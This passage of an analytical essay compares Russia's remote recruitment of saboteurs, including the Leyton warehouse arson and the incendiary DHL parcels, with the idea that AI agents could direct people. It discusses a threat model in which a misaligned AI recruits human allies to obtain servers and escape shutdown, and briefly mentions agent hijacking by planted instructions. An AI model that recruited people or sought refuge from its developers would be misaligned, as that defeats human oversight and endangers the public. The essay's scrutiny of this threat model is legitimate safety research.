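# Remote recruitment by states as a precedent for AI directing human operatives

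## Recruiting strangers by message, and the comparison with AI

Remote proxy recruitment is hiring people online to carry out hostile acts for a state whose officers they never meet. The acts range from putting up stickers to arson, bombing and attempted murder. A handler gives the tasks, checks the results and arranges payment, usually over a messaging app such as Telegram. An intermediary often passes tasks, money or materials from the state to the recruit.

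Russia is the main user of the method in Europe, where the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT) and the think tank Globsec had counted 151 known cases by February 2026, according to ICCT's *More of the Same. Russia's Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026). Other states use it too. In October 2024 Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's domestic security service MI5, accused both Russia and Iran of recruiting criminals to "do their dirty work", ABC News reported in *MI5 spy chief says Russia and Iran are behind a 'staggering' rise*. Ukraine's services have used unsuspecting local people inside Russia for sabotage and assassinations, Joshua Yaffa writes in The New Yorker article *Inside Russia's Secret Campaign of Sabotage in Europe*.

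Some writers on AI are interested in these Russian cases because an AI system can also write messages and send money. If a handler known only by a username can persuade a stranger to burn down a warehouse, an AI system might be able to do the same. Whether that follows depends on what the handlers had besides a way to message and pay their recruits.

### Why Russia began hiring strangers

Until 2022 Russia ran much of its spying in Europe through officers under diplomatic cover at its embassies. European governments expelled them after the invasion of Ukraine. By November 2022 they had expelled over 600 Russian officials, more than 400 of whom MI5 judged to be spies, according to Reuters' *UK MI5 chief says expulsion of Russian spies has delivered significant blow*. Two years later McCallum put the total above 750, according to the BBC's *Russia on mission to cause mayhem on UK streets, warns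 MI5*. The EU also ended a rule that had let holders of Russian diplomatic passports visit most European countries for ninety days without a visa. Yaffa notes that the rule had suited officers on short missions.

Demand for operations rose at the same time. Moscow regards Europe as the rear of the war, where Ukraine's arms and money come from, and a former Polish counterintelligence officer told Yaffa that the Russian services had to take on more tasks with fewer people in place. The services then turned to outsiders. According to The Moscow Times' *Russia Uses Ex-Wagner Operatives to Recruit 'Disposable' Saboteurs in Europe* (2026), Western officials blame the expulsions for the rise of "disposable" agents (a label that others dispute). The officials also say that former recruiters for the Wagner mercenary group, who once signed up fighters in poor Russian regions, now look for Europeans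 short of money.

A commentary in the same paper, *Dismissing Russian Agents as Disposable Misses How Espionage Works* (2026), notes that Soviet services also handled agents remotely when conditions were hostile, by telling them which model of radio to buy. Telegram has since replaced the radio, and remote handling was a second choice both times. McCallum told the BBC that the turn to proxies had made Russian operations less professional and easier to disrupt.

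Russia turned to recruiting by message because it had lost its people on the ground, and an AI system faces a similar problem because it never had any. The comparison is weaker in other respects, because Russia still had its treasury, its criminal contacts and its borders.

### From a first message to a graver task

Recruitment usually begins with an offer. Yaffa reports that from late 2022 European officials noticed bland advertisements for odd jobs in chat groups for Russian speakers, generally promising payment in cryptocurrency. Some recruiters are more open about their purpose. OCCRP's *‘Make a Molotov Cocktail’* (2024) reports that an account called "Privet Bot" ("Hi Bot") advertised at least eight times in a year on a Wagner-linked Telegram channel with 550,000 subscribers, inviting Europeans to join a fight against Ukraine's allies. 24 Канал's *Россия вербует агентов в Европе через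 Discord* (2026) cites a claim by Ukraine's military intelligence that more than 20 million disguised job advertisements appeared on the chat platform Discord in 2026, though Ukraine is a party to the war and the figure deserves some caution.

Contact then tends to move from open channels to private, encrypted chat. A Ukrainian cyber expert quoted in Urbancik's *Putin's secret terror in Germany* believes that Russian services pick out promising people beforehand by tracking which channels they follow and what they like. Telegram replied that only those who run a channel can identify its subscribers.

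In July 2024 a reporter from OCCRP, a network of investigative journalists, answered the Privet Bot advertisement, posing as an Estonian who wanted extra income. The recruiter asked for proof of identity, then asked about military experience and past crimes. He set a practice exercise, asked for a video of it, and promised payment in cryptocurrency after a completed mission, starting at $10,000 for serious attacks. The reporters stopped there. Nobody had tied the account to an attack, but when OCCRP showed the chat to officials from five security agencies, four said it closely resembled cases they knew.

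Handlers give harder jobs to recruits who complete easy ones. Members of a group in the Polish city of Lublin started with flyers and stickers and went on to place cameras along railway lines that carry aid to Ukraine. Their handler later offered $10,000 to anyone who could derail a train, but none of them managed it before the police arrived. A man in Latvia who had gone on Telegram to buy marijuana ended up drawing graffiti outside a NATO centre in Estonia and then photographing a military airbase. Yaffa describes both cases. A small first task costs the handler almost nothing, and the handler can tell from the photograph a recruit sends back that the recruit will do more than chat.

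Remote recruitment works less smoothly than this suggests. Daniil Bardadim, a seventeen-year-old from southern Ukraine, set a fire in the Vilnius branch of IKEA in 2024 on instructions from a user he knew as Q. He did about half of what Q asked, and once sent Q a picture from the internet as proof of a purchase he had never made. He received a used BMW instead of the money he had expected, and he and a friend were soon sleeping in it because they could not afford a hostel.

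### The argument in steps

The idea that AI systems might act through people predates most of these cases. In 2022 Holden Karnofsky argued on his blog, Cold Takes, that one way AIs without bodies could be dangerous was by recruiting human allies through manipulation, deception, threats or sincere promises of good treatment later. These allies might rent servers and buy property where AIs could run safe from shutdown. He called this part of his case necessarily speculative.

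By February 2026 there was something to point to. RentAHuman, a website where AI agents (AI models that pursue a goal over many steps using tools such as email, browsers and payments) hire people for errands, had opened, and Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* connected it with the older warning that a disembodied AI could pay humans to work for it. An essay by Turkel that month set Russia's recruits beside the same marketplace. The pairing is suggestive, because in one case people take orders from a stranger online and in the other AI agents give them. Laid out in steps, the argument goes:

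1. State handlers act on the world only through text and payment.
2. Recruits obey them without meeting them and without knowing whom they serve.
3. AI agents can write messages and make payments.
4. So an AI agent could direct people in the same way.

Premise 3 is the easiest to grant. The legal scholar Krook (2026) points out in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* that an agent with a user's card details or login can message workers on a hiring platform, fill in the forms and pay at the end, though somebody has to give the agent the card details first. Attackers used to look for accomplices through slow channels such as dark-web forums, and *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) argues that agents that hire through software remove much of that friction. AI also seems able to handle the recruiting chat. Despite its name, Privet Bot was mostly a person, with pre-programmed menus only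 for language and country, but that person exchanged brisk, short messages with recruits that current AI models could easily write.

Premise 2 has decent support. The three young men who lit the Leyton warehouse fire in London did not know they were working for Russia, according to the British investigation cited in Sahuquillo's *Students recruited via Telegram, amateur saboteurs and hitmen* (2026). A German security source told OCCRP that such people often cannot say whether they serve organised crime or a secret service. Euractiv's *How money drives Russia’s sabotage campaign in Europe* (2026) states that "money, not ideology, recruits disposable agents", and a Polish officer told Yaffa that pro-Russian feeling was the main driver for only two of sixty-two suspects. Recruiting with pay is easier for a handler, and would be for an AI, because the recruiter does not have to share the recruit's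 beliefs or fake them well.

A recruit who acts "without knowing" may not know whom the task serves, or may not know what the task really is. Bardadim said he did not know whom he was serving, and spoke of commercial disputes, but he began to guess what the task was once he saw the shopping list. Cases in which people carried on after guessing are better evidence of their need for money, or their fear, than of the power of a well-written message.

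Premise 1 is the weak one because a lone handler with a phone is seldom the whole operation. A handler can work from far away; an expert at the defence think tank RUSI remarked in The Guardian's *‘Disposable’ operatives for hire are a new menace for western countries* (2026) that handler and agent need not share a time zone. But a European intelligence official told Yaffa that, by their estimate, at least three layers on average separate a recruit from a Russian officer, and a Polish officer described a pyramid with separate people for payments, explosives and cars. Schuurman (2026), in *Mapping Russia’s covert low-level agent networks in Europe*, studied 145 such agents and found hierarchical networks in which officers appear to work through handlers and intermediaries.

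Some of those people meet in person. Bardadim never saw Q, but he knew the intermediary, Serhiy Chaliy, from his home town. Chaliy had once employed him at a gas station, brought him to Warsaw, lent him money for food and lodging, and offered him the job in person at a McDonald's. Bardadim later claimed that he had thought of refusing his last assignment but was afraid Chaliy would be angry. A stranger who only sends text messages doesn't have that kind of influence. But the man in Latvia seems to have dealt with his handler over Telegram, so the premise that strangers are recruited by message may hold for only some operations.

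### What a state may add

The main objection to the argument starts from this weakness. The recruit sees only text and payment, but the operations may succeed because of what the state supplies out of the recruit's sight. Five conditions could explain their success.

- Money is a supply of funds that can reach recruits without exposing the sponsor. Single jobs are cheap (three men who left coffins near the Eiffel Tower said they had several hundred euros for it), and the harder part is moving the money. Kinga Redlowska, who studies illicit finance, observed in The Times' *Russia’s ‘disposable’ saboteurs spread chaos across Europe* (2026) that cryptocurrency and informal cash services move quickly while legal cooperation across borders does not.

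- Knowledge of targets means knowing which places or people are worth attacking, and enough about them to give useful orders. Q had Bardadim film a particular shop in advance. The man behind Privet Bot supplied much less, and told his supposed recruit to go and find fuel depots himself.

- Materials are the physical things that a task requires and that the recruit cannot readily get, such as explosives. Graffiti needs nothing of the kind. Bombs do, and somebody has to make them and leave them where the recruit can pick them up.

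- Acceptance of losses is the sponsor's ability to carry on when recruits fail or the police catch them. Russia has a great deal of it, because, as The Times quotes Redlowska, even a failed attack spreads fear and drains security resources. An Estonian security expert called the method "trash fishing" in OCCRP, with a poor catch and tiny costs. An AI that wanted fear might be in the same position. One that wanted a particular server rented, and kept running, would not be.

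- A safe haven is a place where the country under attack cannot arrest the handler or shut the handler down. Polish investigators assume, Yaffa reports, that Q was Oleksandr Varivoda, a Ukrainian who lives in Krasnodar, in Russia.

On the last condition, the Russian cases are an awkward match for Karnofsky's scenario. A handler in Krasnodar already has a haven when he writes his first message, while Karnofsky's AIs recruit people partly to get one. The AIs would therefore have to do their riskiest recruiting while their developers could still switch them off.

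### Whose aims the recruit serves

"An AI could direct people" can also mean three different things, depending on the principal, the party whose aims the operation serves. A state might use AI to write its advertisements and run its chats, which would save it labour while keeping all five conditions in place. A criminal might do the same with his own money and choice of target, but in most cases he would have no safe haven. Or a misaligned AI might act for itself, and it would have to obtain the five conditions on its own or do without them. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) defines such a system as one that autonomously pursues a goal contrary to that of its developers or users.

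The International AI Safety Report 2026 similarly separates malicious use, where a person intends the harm, from malfunctions, where the system itself goes wrong, as summarised in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. The report counts loss of control, in which an AI system operates beyond anyone's control, as a malfunction and still treats it as hypothetical, according to the summary by ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Krook mentions that an outsider can plant instructions that hijack somebody else's agent. This belongs with criminal use because the aims are the outsider's, although it looks like misalignment because the agent acts against its user.

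Plenty of hiring by AI agents involves none of these principals. Semafor reports that one agent helping to run a convention noticed that the beer was low and paid a person to bring more. That supports premise 3 but is not evidence of hostile aims. Similarly, if a state recruited saboteurs with AI-written messages, that would show that people obey such messages, but not whether an AI could find the money or stay out of reach without a state behind it. Karnofsky warned about misaligned AI, and cases in which Russia paid give less support to that warning than to concerns about the other two principals.

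Each of the following cases therefore tests a different premise or condition. The Leyton fire shows how far an operation could get through messages and promised payment. The incendiary parcels add materials and people who did not know what they were carrying. Iran's recruitment of Israelis tests whether people will obey a handler in an enemy country. Cases of remote handlers with no state behind them show which of the five conditions an operation can do without. Cases in which AI agents have already hired, managed or deceived people test premise 3. They also test whether people still do as they are told when the sender is a machine, which the Russian cases cannot settle.

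## The Leyton warehouse fire, London, March 2024

The fire in Leyton, east London, is the best-documented case of remote proxy recruitment because police recovered the organiser's phone and prosecutors showed his messages to a jury. The judge's sentencing remarks, *Rex v Dylan Earl and others* (Central Criminal Court, 2025), give the fullest account.

### From a chat group to a first task

Dylan Earl was nineteen when he joined a Telegram channel called AP WAGNER CHAT on 23 June 2023. He lived with his parents in Leicestershire, worked for his father and dealt in cocaine. The channel had 47 other members, who wrote in Russian. Earl estimated that he knew about thirty words of the language. AP (2025) reports that he later used Google to translate his exchanges with his handler.

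Earl approached Wagner first. In March 2024 he asked a pro-Russian account called Minsk KGB about going to fight in Ukraine, saying he needed a fresh start, according to BBC's *Why small-time criminals burned a London warehouse for Russia's mercenary group Wagner*. He was also in touch with an account that used the names Privet Bot and Lucky Strike. On 16 March the handler behind that account gave Earl his first task, to get photographs and videos of a warehouse on an industrial estate and of its owners, because they were sending aid to Ukraine. The handler also asked that day whether Earl could get into bank accounts holding money meant for Ukraine, or obtain frozen Russian funds. Asking this of a small-time drug dealer suggests that the handler knew little about his recruit and was trying whatever came to mind.

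Accounts differ on how long the two had been talking by then. The Week's *How did the Wagner Group recruit young British men for arson attack?* cites a New York Times report that the first order came within 24 hours, while Edwards, in *Drug dealer who organized Russia-linked arson attack in UK jailed*, puts it within days of first contact. The judge said only that Earl "quickly became connected" to the account after joining the channel, so they could have been in contact for months. The warehouse burned four days after the first task, which left little time for gradual grooming in between.

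The handler promised about £9,000, according to the BBC's *Dealer waged 'sustained terror campaign' for Russia in UK*. NBC News' *Russia's latest war tactic* also quotes the handler offering to make Earl rich and get him citizenships and passports.

### The fire and what the men knew

Earl lived a hundred miles from the warehouse and needed people in London. He found Jake Reeves in a Telegram group set up to connect criminals. Reeves, a cleaner at Gatwick Airport who needed money for ketamine, went to Nii Mensah, a friend from college who was off work with an injured leg. Mensah then messaged Earl to offer three people and a car. He brought in Jakeem Rose, who lived near him, and Ugnius Asmena, who was nineteen and effectively homeless. Asmena found the driver, Paul English, a 61-year-old he knew through his mother.

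They set off on the night of 20 March and bought petrol on the way. Rose lit the fire while Mensah filmed it and streamed the video to Earl. The two units housed Oddisey and Meest UK, logistics firms that sent parcels to Ukraine, including equipment for the Starlink satellite internet service. Yevhen Harasym, a lorry driver who had been trying to sleep in his cab, fought the flames with an extinguisher until he had to move his lorry. Sixty firefighters came, and residents left flats in a building five metres from the warehouse wall. Nobody was hurt. The judge put the overall damage at about £1.3 million, including nearly £200,000 in losses to the two firms.

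The men at the scene knew they were committing arson, but not why anyone wanted the warehouse burned. Prosecutors accepted that Mensah, Rose and Asmena learned the reason only afterwards. The evidence on Reeves is conflicting. NBC News reports that he understood beforehand that the order was Russian, but the judge sentenced him on the basis that he found out later. Reeves told a probation officer he had heard only that the target was a "bad person".

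Neither Reeves nor Mensah backed out once they learned who was behind the job. Reeves boasted to a friend that he had a contact with work for Wagner, and the judge found that Mensah was quite prepared to consider working with Earl and Reeves again. Their ignorance may have made the first job easier to arrange, but it can't have been the reason they were willing.

### Missing wages and a second plot

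About half an hour after the fire started, Earl's handler sent him a one-word message in Russian, "Excellent." But the handler soon complained that Earl had rushed into the arson without approval and that paying for it would now be impossible. Lotta Hakala, an analyst at Finland's security service, told AP that Russian services try to keep strict control of such operations but that sometimes the control "does not hold". In Leyton the handler had little control over Earl and could punish him only by withholding the fee.

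Earl told a psychiatrist that he received €5,000 in cryptocurrency. He told Reeves that the job had not met Wagner's standards and that Reeves would get nothing. Reeves said he had been expecting £8,000. Mensah said Reeves had offered him £20,000, and the judge saw no evidence that he ever received it. These figures come from the men themselves, who had reasons to misstate them, but if they are roughly right, the promised sums grew down the chain and came to far exceed what Wagner had offered Earl. In later British cases, recruits more often than not were never paid, according to a Reuters report carried in MCAC's *Amateur saboteurs*.

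Reeves stayed involved although he had not been paid. The judge accepted that he may have kept discussing the next job to persuade or trick Earl into paying him for the last one. Owing a recruit money can keep him involved for a while, but the Leyton case does not show how long, because police intervened within weeks.

The next target was Yevgeny Chichvarkin, a Russian exile who had criticised Putin and driven lorries of medical aid to Ukraine. Wagner wanted his Mayfair wine shop, Hedonism, and his restaurant, Hide, burned down. There was also a plan to kidnap him and send him to prison in Russia. Earl got somebody to film the premises. Reeves asked Mensah whether he knew anyone who would attack them for £20,000 to £30,000. Earl also approached Ashton Evans, a small-time dealer in South Wales who bought cocaine from him, and the two agreed on £25,000. This time the handler insisted on approving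 the time and place.

The handler also wanted a larger network, and asked Earl whether he had friends among hooligans or acquaintances in the IRA. Earl boasted of connections to the IRA and to "murderers, kidnappers, soldiers, drug dealers". But Earl asked Evans whether he could put him in touch with the IRA, and Evans had no such contact. The handler had no way to check Earl's claims over chat, although the judge thought some of the handler's replies showed that he recognised the more obvious boasting.

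### How police traced the group

Detectives in Waltham Forest first investigated the fire as an ordinary arson. Ten days later, someone burned a warehouse in Madrid belonging to the same company. When London officers heard about it, the Metropolitan Police's Counter Terrorism Command took over the case, according to Counter Terrorism Policing's *Men who organised Russia-backed arson at London warehouse jailed*. NBC News reports no suggestion that Earl or Reeves had links to attacks elsewhere in Europe. So the clue that this was more than a local crime came from the choice of targets, which the recruits did not control. A sponsor that attacks the same company in two countries can be detected this way even if it hides its messages well.

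The rest of the investigation was routine detective work. Cameras at the estate and along the roads showed the red Kia Picanto, which English had registered in his own name, and phone records helped establish where the men had been. According to the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which brought the case, Rose had dropped a large knife with his DNA on it at the scene.

Police arrested Earl on 10 April, three weeks after the fire and before any of the men who had been there. They took 56 gigabytes of data from his phone, including 5,702 instant messages, and found his contact with Wagner and evidence of the Mayfair plot. Earl had told Evans to delete messages, and police never recovered much of that conversation, but Earl had kept many other conversations. Reeves and Mensah were in custody within nine days of Earl's arrest. Police arrested Evans in May, and Rose and Asmena on 1 August.

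In October 2025 Mrs Justice Cheema-Grubb sentenced Earl to 17 years in custody and a further six on licence. She gave Reeves 12 years in custody, Mensah nine, Rose eight for the arson and Asmena seven, each with a year on licence. The jury had convicted Evans of failing to report the Mayfair plot, and he received nine years, including a term for drug dealing. The jury cleared English, who said he had not known what his passengers were going to do. Earl and Reeves were the first people convicted under the National Security Act 2023, which covers hostile activity on behalf of foreign states.

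### The account behind the messages

When OCCRP tested Privet Bot in July 2024, three months after Earl's arrest, nobody had publicly tied the account to an attack. Earl's trial later made the connection public. Police had found the account on his phone, and Sky News reported that the prosecutor told the jury Privet Bot, "aka 'Lucky Strike'", had acted on Wagner's behalf. The judge referred to the account by name throughout. Russia denies involvement in sabotage. Kevin Riehle, an intelligence scholar who gave evidence at the trial, thought that Russian military intelligence had probably acted through Wagner.

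Comparing the reporters' test with the trial suggests that the recruiter valued people who could bring in others. Valeri Ivanov, the Estonian the reporters invented, told the recruiter he was working alone. The recruiter replied "Too bad", because a group could do more. He then offered Ivanov options that included burning a military vehicle or committing murder, and left him to propose his own targets. Earl, who had contacts, received an address and repeated praise for being Wagner's "dagger in Europe". The difference may only reflect when each man wrote.

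A source in a German security agency told OCCRP that such agents were "cheap, fast and safe". A spokeswoman for Estonia's security service said that causing panic is enough for an attack to succeed, regardless of how much property burns.

At the sentencing hearing, Earl's barrister said that the Russians had been "trash fishing" with a chatbot and that Earl was "easy meat" (Gardham, 2025, *Ringleader behind arson attack and kidnap plot was 'groomed' by Russian chatbot*). OCCRP's Estonian expert also used the phrase "trash fishing". Privet Bot was mostly a person, however, so the chatbot label is misleading and the fire is not direct evidence of what an AI can get people to do. The judge also rejected the idea that anyone had groomed Earl into it, and found that his main motive was "simple and ugly greed".

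After the journalists wrote to Telegram, the company blocked app users with EU phone numbers from several of the channels that had carried the account's advertisements, though people could still open the channels in a browser. Telegram said that no EU authority had ever reported the channels through the official route.

### The chain, link by link

| Link | How the two knew each other | What passed between them |
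|---|---|---|
| Handler to Earl | Telegram only | A target, praise, promises, some cryptocurrency |
| Earl to Reeves | A Telegram group for criminals | The job and a promise of pay |
| Reeves to Mensah | Friends from college | The same job and a larger promise |
| Earl to Mensah | Introduced by Reeves, never met | Pictures of the site, then live video back |
| Mensah to Rose and Asmena | Rose was a friend who lived nearby | An invitation to join |
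| Asmena to English | Through Asmena's mother | A request to drive |

The job was passed from Russia to Leicestershire, and then to Reeves in Croydon, through written messages and promises. The judge said that Earl offered it to Reeves on 20 March, the day of the fire. After that it passed between people who knew each other, and within hours four men were in a car. A stranger messaging each man separately probably could not have assembled that group so fast.

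Earl was himself a kind of remote handler. His barrister told the court that he never left his bedroom and never met the people he recruited. The judge called this argument "rather an old-fashioned view" of what makes an agent dangerous. In other attempts, Earl offered to pay for intelligence from a man who said he was a serving British soldier, and he discussed burning a warehouse in the Czech Republic with a man in Slovakia. As far as the court's remarks show, neither approach produced anything. Someone he paid or persuaded did film Mayfair for him, so text alone could get a video made, but the approach that led to a fire was to a stranger who had friends.

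This weakens premise 1 of the argument, that handlers act only through text and payment, but less than it might seem to, because Wagner didn't supply the necessary friendships. Reeves already had them, and a handler with no state behind him would have gained the same access to them through Reeves. An AI agent that reached one person like Reeves might therefore not need to recruit a whole crew.

Wagner did supply its name, which an outsider would struggle to match. Earl sought out Wagner and told an online contact that he worked for a private military company. Novinite's *Wagner Operatives Recruited to Carry Out Sabotage Across Europe* (2026) cites European officials who say that Wagner's recruiters and propagandists gave Russian intelligence a ready-made way to reach particular audiences. An impostor could have claimed to represent Wagner in a private chat, but would have had trouble getting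 Wagner's main Telegram channel to advertise him.

The name mattered only to Earl, however, since Reeves and the men in the car agreed to the first job without having heard it. Even Earl might have worked for somebody else, as the judge was sure that he was ready to use his contacts to make money and "didn't mind who you were doing it for". An outsider's main difficulty would have been finding him. British security officials are unsure how involved any state is in some of the newer cases, and told Reuters that the handlers could be freelancers or gangs hoping for cash or favours (Al-Monitor, 2026).

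### One recruiter and a dozen recruits

Earl approached Wagner himself, but Oemis Romagoza Durruthy, a Cuban who teaches Latin dance in the northern Russian city of Petrozavodsk, sought out his recruits. His results give some idea of how much one person can do remotely. He advertised on Telegram in 2024 under the names Adrian and Dios ("God"), according to DW's *Cuban dance teacher ordered EU sabotage attacks from Russia* (2026). One notice, posted in Russian in a chat about jobs in Poland, offered work as a photographer. Another, in Spanish, asked for people with military experience and promised $1,500 plus a bonus for each operation.

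DW and three other European broadcasters traced at least a dozen recruits to him. UNITED24 Media's summary of their findings, *By Day, He Taught Salsa in Russia*, reports that he ordered fires in Poland, the Czech Republic, Romania and Lithuania over four months. Most of the recruits came from Spanish-speaking countries, so he was moving people to the targets, whereas Earl had used men who already lived in the target's city.

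Luis Alfonso Murillo Diosa was a Colombian former soldier whose family's coffee business had fallen into debt. He wanted to join the Ukrainian army for the pay, and was asking about it in a Facebook group when Durruthy offered him "special tasks" in Europe instead. Durruthy arranged his flights, lodging and ground transport without meeting him. In July 2024 Murillo arrived in Bucharest and received a satellite image with a waste plant and an oil well marked on it. Romanian authorities detained him near the plant after he took photographs but before he lit anything. He said he never meant to start a fire and only wanted a way to reach Europe and then Ukraine. A court sentenced him to six years for attempted sabotage.

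Murillo's story is self-serving, but a handler who communicates only by message has no good way to tell a committed recruit from one who wants a free flight. *Podpalić Europę* ("Setting Europe on Fire"; Mierzyńska, 2026) counts at least nine recruits but attributes three fires, at building depots in Warsaw and Radom and a bus depot in Prague, to a single Colombian. An AI could write far more advertisements than a human recruiter and answer all the replies at once. That would help it find people, but would do less about recruits who accept the plane ticket and then stall, or whom police detain on their first outing.

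Mierzyńska reports that two officers of the Russian services, a colonel and his son, ran the network with Durruthy. He therefore gained his dozen recruits in a few months through his chats and the support of an organisation that could choose targets and presumably paid for the travel. That number probably overstates what messages alone can do. Fernandez (2026) reports in *Cuban Dance Instructor Orchestrated Sabotage Attacks Across Europe from Russia* that Lithuanian prosecutors have put Durruthy on an international wanted list. The listing is of limited use to them while he stays in Russia.

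### Which of the five conditions were present

Very little money was involved at Leyton. The only payment in evidence is the €5,000 that Earl said he received. His phone held a screenshot of £58,425 in cryptocurrency, so he could have financed the fire himself. An AI agent with access to a modest account could afford as much, especially if it failed to pay what it promised, as everyone in this case did.

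Wagner also knew enough to choose its targets. It picked the warehouse for its work with Ukraine, where the firms regularly sent lorries, and it chose Chichvarkin, a public critic of Putin with a well-known shop. Neither choice seems to have required a spy, since anyone who could search the internet could probably have drawn up a similar list.

Wagner supplied no materials, since the men bought their petrol at a filling station on the way.

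Wagner was plainly willing to lose recruits. Privet Bot was still advertising in July 2024, after police had arrested Earl, Reeves and Mensah. Wagner could do without the Leyton group, whereas a sponsor that needed Earl in particular would have lost him three weeks after his first success.

The handler's safe haven became important on 10 April, when police opened Earl's phone and found the handler's messages. It had made no difference to the fire, which was over before anyone was looking for a handler. The judge said that no Russian national had been "exposed to discovery or capture". The messages could have led police to a handler in Britain, or to an AI agent running on servers that a British court or the agent's developer could reach.

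## Incendiary parcels and bomb carriers who did not know what they carried

The Leyton fire needed only petrol, but the four parcels that a man posted in Vilnius four months later, on 19 July 2024, contained home-made incendiary devices. A recruit with a phone and a promise of money could not easily have obtained these. Someone had to make them, hide them among ordinary goods and get them to the man who posted them. The parcels are therefore better evidence than the Leyton fire of what a state supplies when messages and money are not enough.

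### Four parcels from Vilnius

The sender used ordinary delivery companies. DHL flew two of the parcels towards Britain, and DPD took the other two towards Poland by lorry, according to Lrytas' trial report, *Vilniaus apygardos teisme pradėta garsinti DHL padegamųjų siuntų bylos medžiagą* (2026). The devices were packed among massagers and toiletries. Three of the four parcels caught fire. The damage figures below come from the indictment, as reported in BNS's *Nagrinėjant padegamųjų siuntų bylą apklaustas vienas DHL vadovų* (2026).

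| Parcel | What happened | Alleged damage |
|---|---|---|
| DHL, by air to Britain | Caught fire at Leipzig airport early on 20 July, just before loading onto a connecting flight | €126,000 |
| DPD, by lorry to Poland | Caught fire near Warsaw on the night of 21 July | Almost €62,000 |
| DHL, by air to Britain | Caught fire in a Birmingham warehouse about a day later | Almost €400,000 |
| DPD, by lorry to Poland | Failed because of a fault, and the authorities seized it | None |

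The Leipzig fire came close to being much worse. Philippe Bauer, who is responsible for security at DHL, told the Vilnius court that the plane was due to leave at 5.30 and the device ignited at 5.43. "We were lucky that the plane was late," he said. DHL had X-rayed its parcels without noticing the devices, and Bauer conceded that its precautions at the time were inadequate.

DHL logs where each parcel sits in a container, so once investigators knew where the fire had started, they could work out which of 140 parcels had been there. Both DHL parcels had come from Vilnius. The fourth parcel failed, leaving the authorities an intact device to examine.

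Investigators also found that two test packages had gone to the United States and Canada, and they found two more in Amsterdam addressed to the same countries, according to *Joint investigation team disrupts group using self-igniting parcels for terrorist attacks* (2026) by Eurojust, the EU agency that coordinates cross-border prosecutions. The Moscow Times' *Russia Linked to 151 Hybrid Warfare Operations in Europe Since 2022* reports that current and former CIA officials told The Washington Post that the July fires may themselves have been rehearsals for attacks on transatlantic cargo flights. That remains an inference about what the organisers meant to do next, but a sponsor that pays for shipments meant to damage nothing is planning further ahead than the Wagner handler was in Leyton.

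The tests also left evidence behind. Lithuania's State Security Department (VSD) describes how police forces compared their cases, identified the two packages sent across the Atlantic and could then find the pair in Amsterdam.

### What the couriers knew

Five men aged 23 to 69 are on trial in Vilnius: two Ukrainians, a Lithuanian, a Russian and a dual Russian-Lithuanian citizen. Officials describe them as intermediaries and people who carried out tasks, and say the organisers belong to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, and are out of reach in Russia. According to the account on VSD's site, the work was strictly divided, with some people transporting parcels or incendiary materials, others handing them on, and others hiding them in prepared caches.

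Daniil Jencius, the dual citizen, gave the court the most detailed account of one of these jobs. He was working in the Lithuanian port of Klaipėda when he learned that his mother had cancer, and went to join her in Kaliningrad, the Russian territory between Lithuania and Poland. Short of money, he posted notices online offering to carry things across the border. Like Earl, he offered his services before a recruiter approached him. A man calling himself Tomas answered, and the two met in Kaliningrad.

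BNS reports that Tomas first sent Jencius to the Lithuanian city of Kaunas to bury SIM cards in a cemetery. Jencius couldn't find the right grave, so he received new instructions by phone and buried them at the zoo instead. He earned 50,000 roubles, or about €500. A week or two later Tomas sent him to Kaunas again. A taxi was waiting for him on the Lithuanian side of the border, and he went on to pick up a bag of creams, sex toys and other items from a storage building. Tomas told him to clean the items, send a photograph and hide the bag in bushes in a park. The prosecutor says the bag was connected with the fires, because the incendiary parcels contained the same sort of jars, with chemicals in them.

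Jencius told the court that he knew he was breaking the law but thought the offence was minor, perhaps involving drugs. He said he drank throughout these trips to give himself courage. "I admit everything," he said, but he denied knowing that he was working for a terrorist group.

The man accused of posting the parcels, Aleksandras Šuranovas, claims to have known even less. In Lrytas' *Teismas nusprendė, kad kaltinamasis padegamųjų siuntų byloje A. Šuranovas turi likti su* (2026), he says that somebody offered him money to send parcels abroad and that he suspected nothing. When asked why he and the others were in court, he said someone had set them up. But the indictment accuses him of using a false identity to send the parcels. If he did, he presumably suspected that something was wrong, though he might have thought it was smuggling.

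Both accounts need some caution because ignorance is the men's defence. Jencius's is easier to believe because he admits to so much else. His €500 fee is also plausible for moving contraband, but that proves little, since other recruits have knowingly started fires for small sums. The ignorance the two men claim is also fairly limited, as neither says he thought he was working for a legitimate business.

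DHL and DPD were the only couriers that certainly did not know what they were carrying. Nobody had to recruit them, and they moved the devices across several borders for the price of postage.

### How remote the operation was

Eurojust says that the organisers recruited and instructed people through an online messaging service and often paid them in cryptocurrency. Many of the recruits were poor or otherwise vulnerable. According to Lrytas, Lithuanian investigators say the organisers also looked for people through acquaintances.

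Jencius's case combined remote and in-person handling. Tomas gave instructions by phone while Jencius was in Lithuania, but he met him beforehand and again in Kaliningrad to pay him. The safe haven kept Tomas out of prison, and it also let him assess Jencius in person and pay him after each trip without Lithuanian police being able to interrupt. An AI agent that found Jencius's notice could have answered it just as easily, but it could not then have met him in person, and some couriers might not make a second trip without having met anybody.

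The bag Jencius collected was already waiting in the storage building, and somebody else had to pick it up from the park. None of this required him to know anyone in Lithuania. At Leyton, the job passed between recruits who were already friends. In Lithuania, the organisers had to arrange the connections themselves, using storage places, taxis and hiding spots, and coordinate each person's movements with the next person's. Organisers can do all that by message, provided that somebody reliable at each end puts the right thing in the right place.

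Euronews (2025) reports that searches in several countries found 6 kg of explosives, so the network had supplies beyond the four parcels. It also seems to have done other work. The BBC's *Lithuania charges 15 over alleged Russian-backed parcel bombs* reports that prosecutors named men whom they also accuse over the fire that Bardadim set at the Vilnius IKEA. If the prosecutors are right, Bardadim and the people who moved the incendiary parcels were working for parts of the same organisation, and his job required the least from the organisation.

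Lithuania announced charges against fifteen people in September 2025. By March 2026 Eurojust had counted 22 suspects in Lithuania and Poland, and prosecutors had sent one case to court in each country. The Vilnius trial opened on 17 April 2026, according to BTA's *Lithuania Parcel Trial* (2026). That September the judges watched recordings, including one of a man packing a parcel, according to Daily Baltic's *Court begins reviewing recordings in DHL incendiary parcel case* (2026). In mid-October they were still reviewing documents, and all five men on trial had pleaded not guilty. The account of who did what is therefore still the prosecution's, although the fires and the parcels' route are well established.

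### Nova Poshta and the drone at Leipzig

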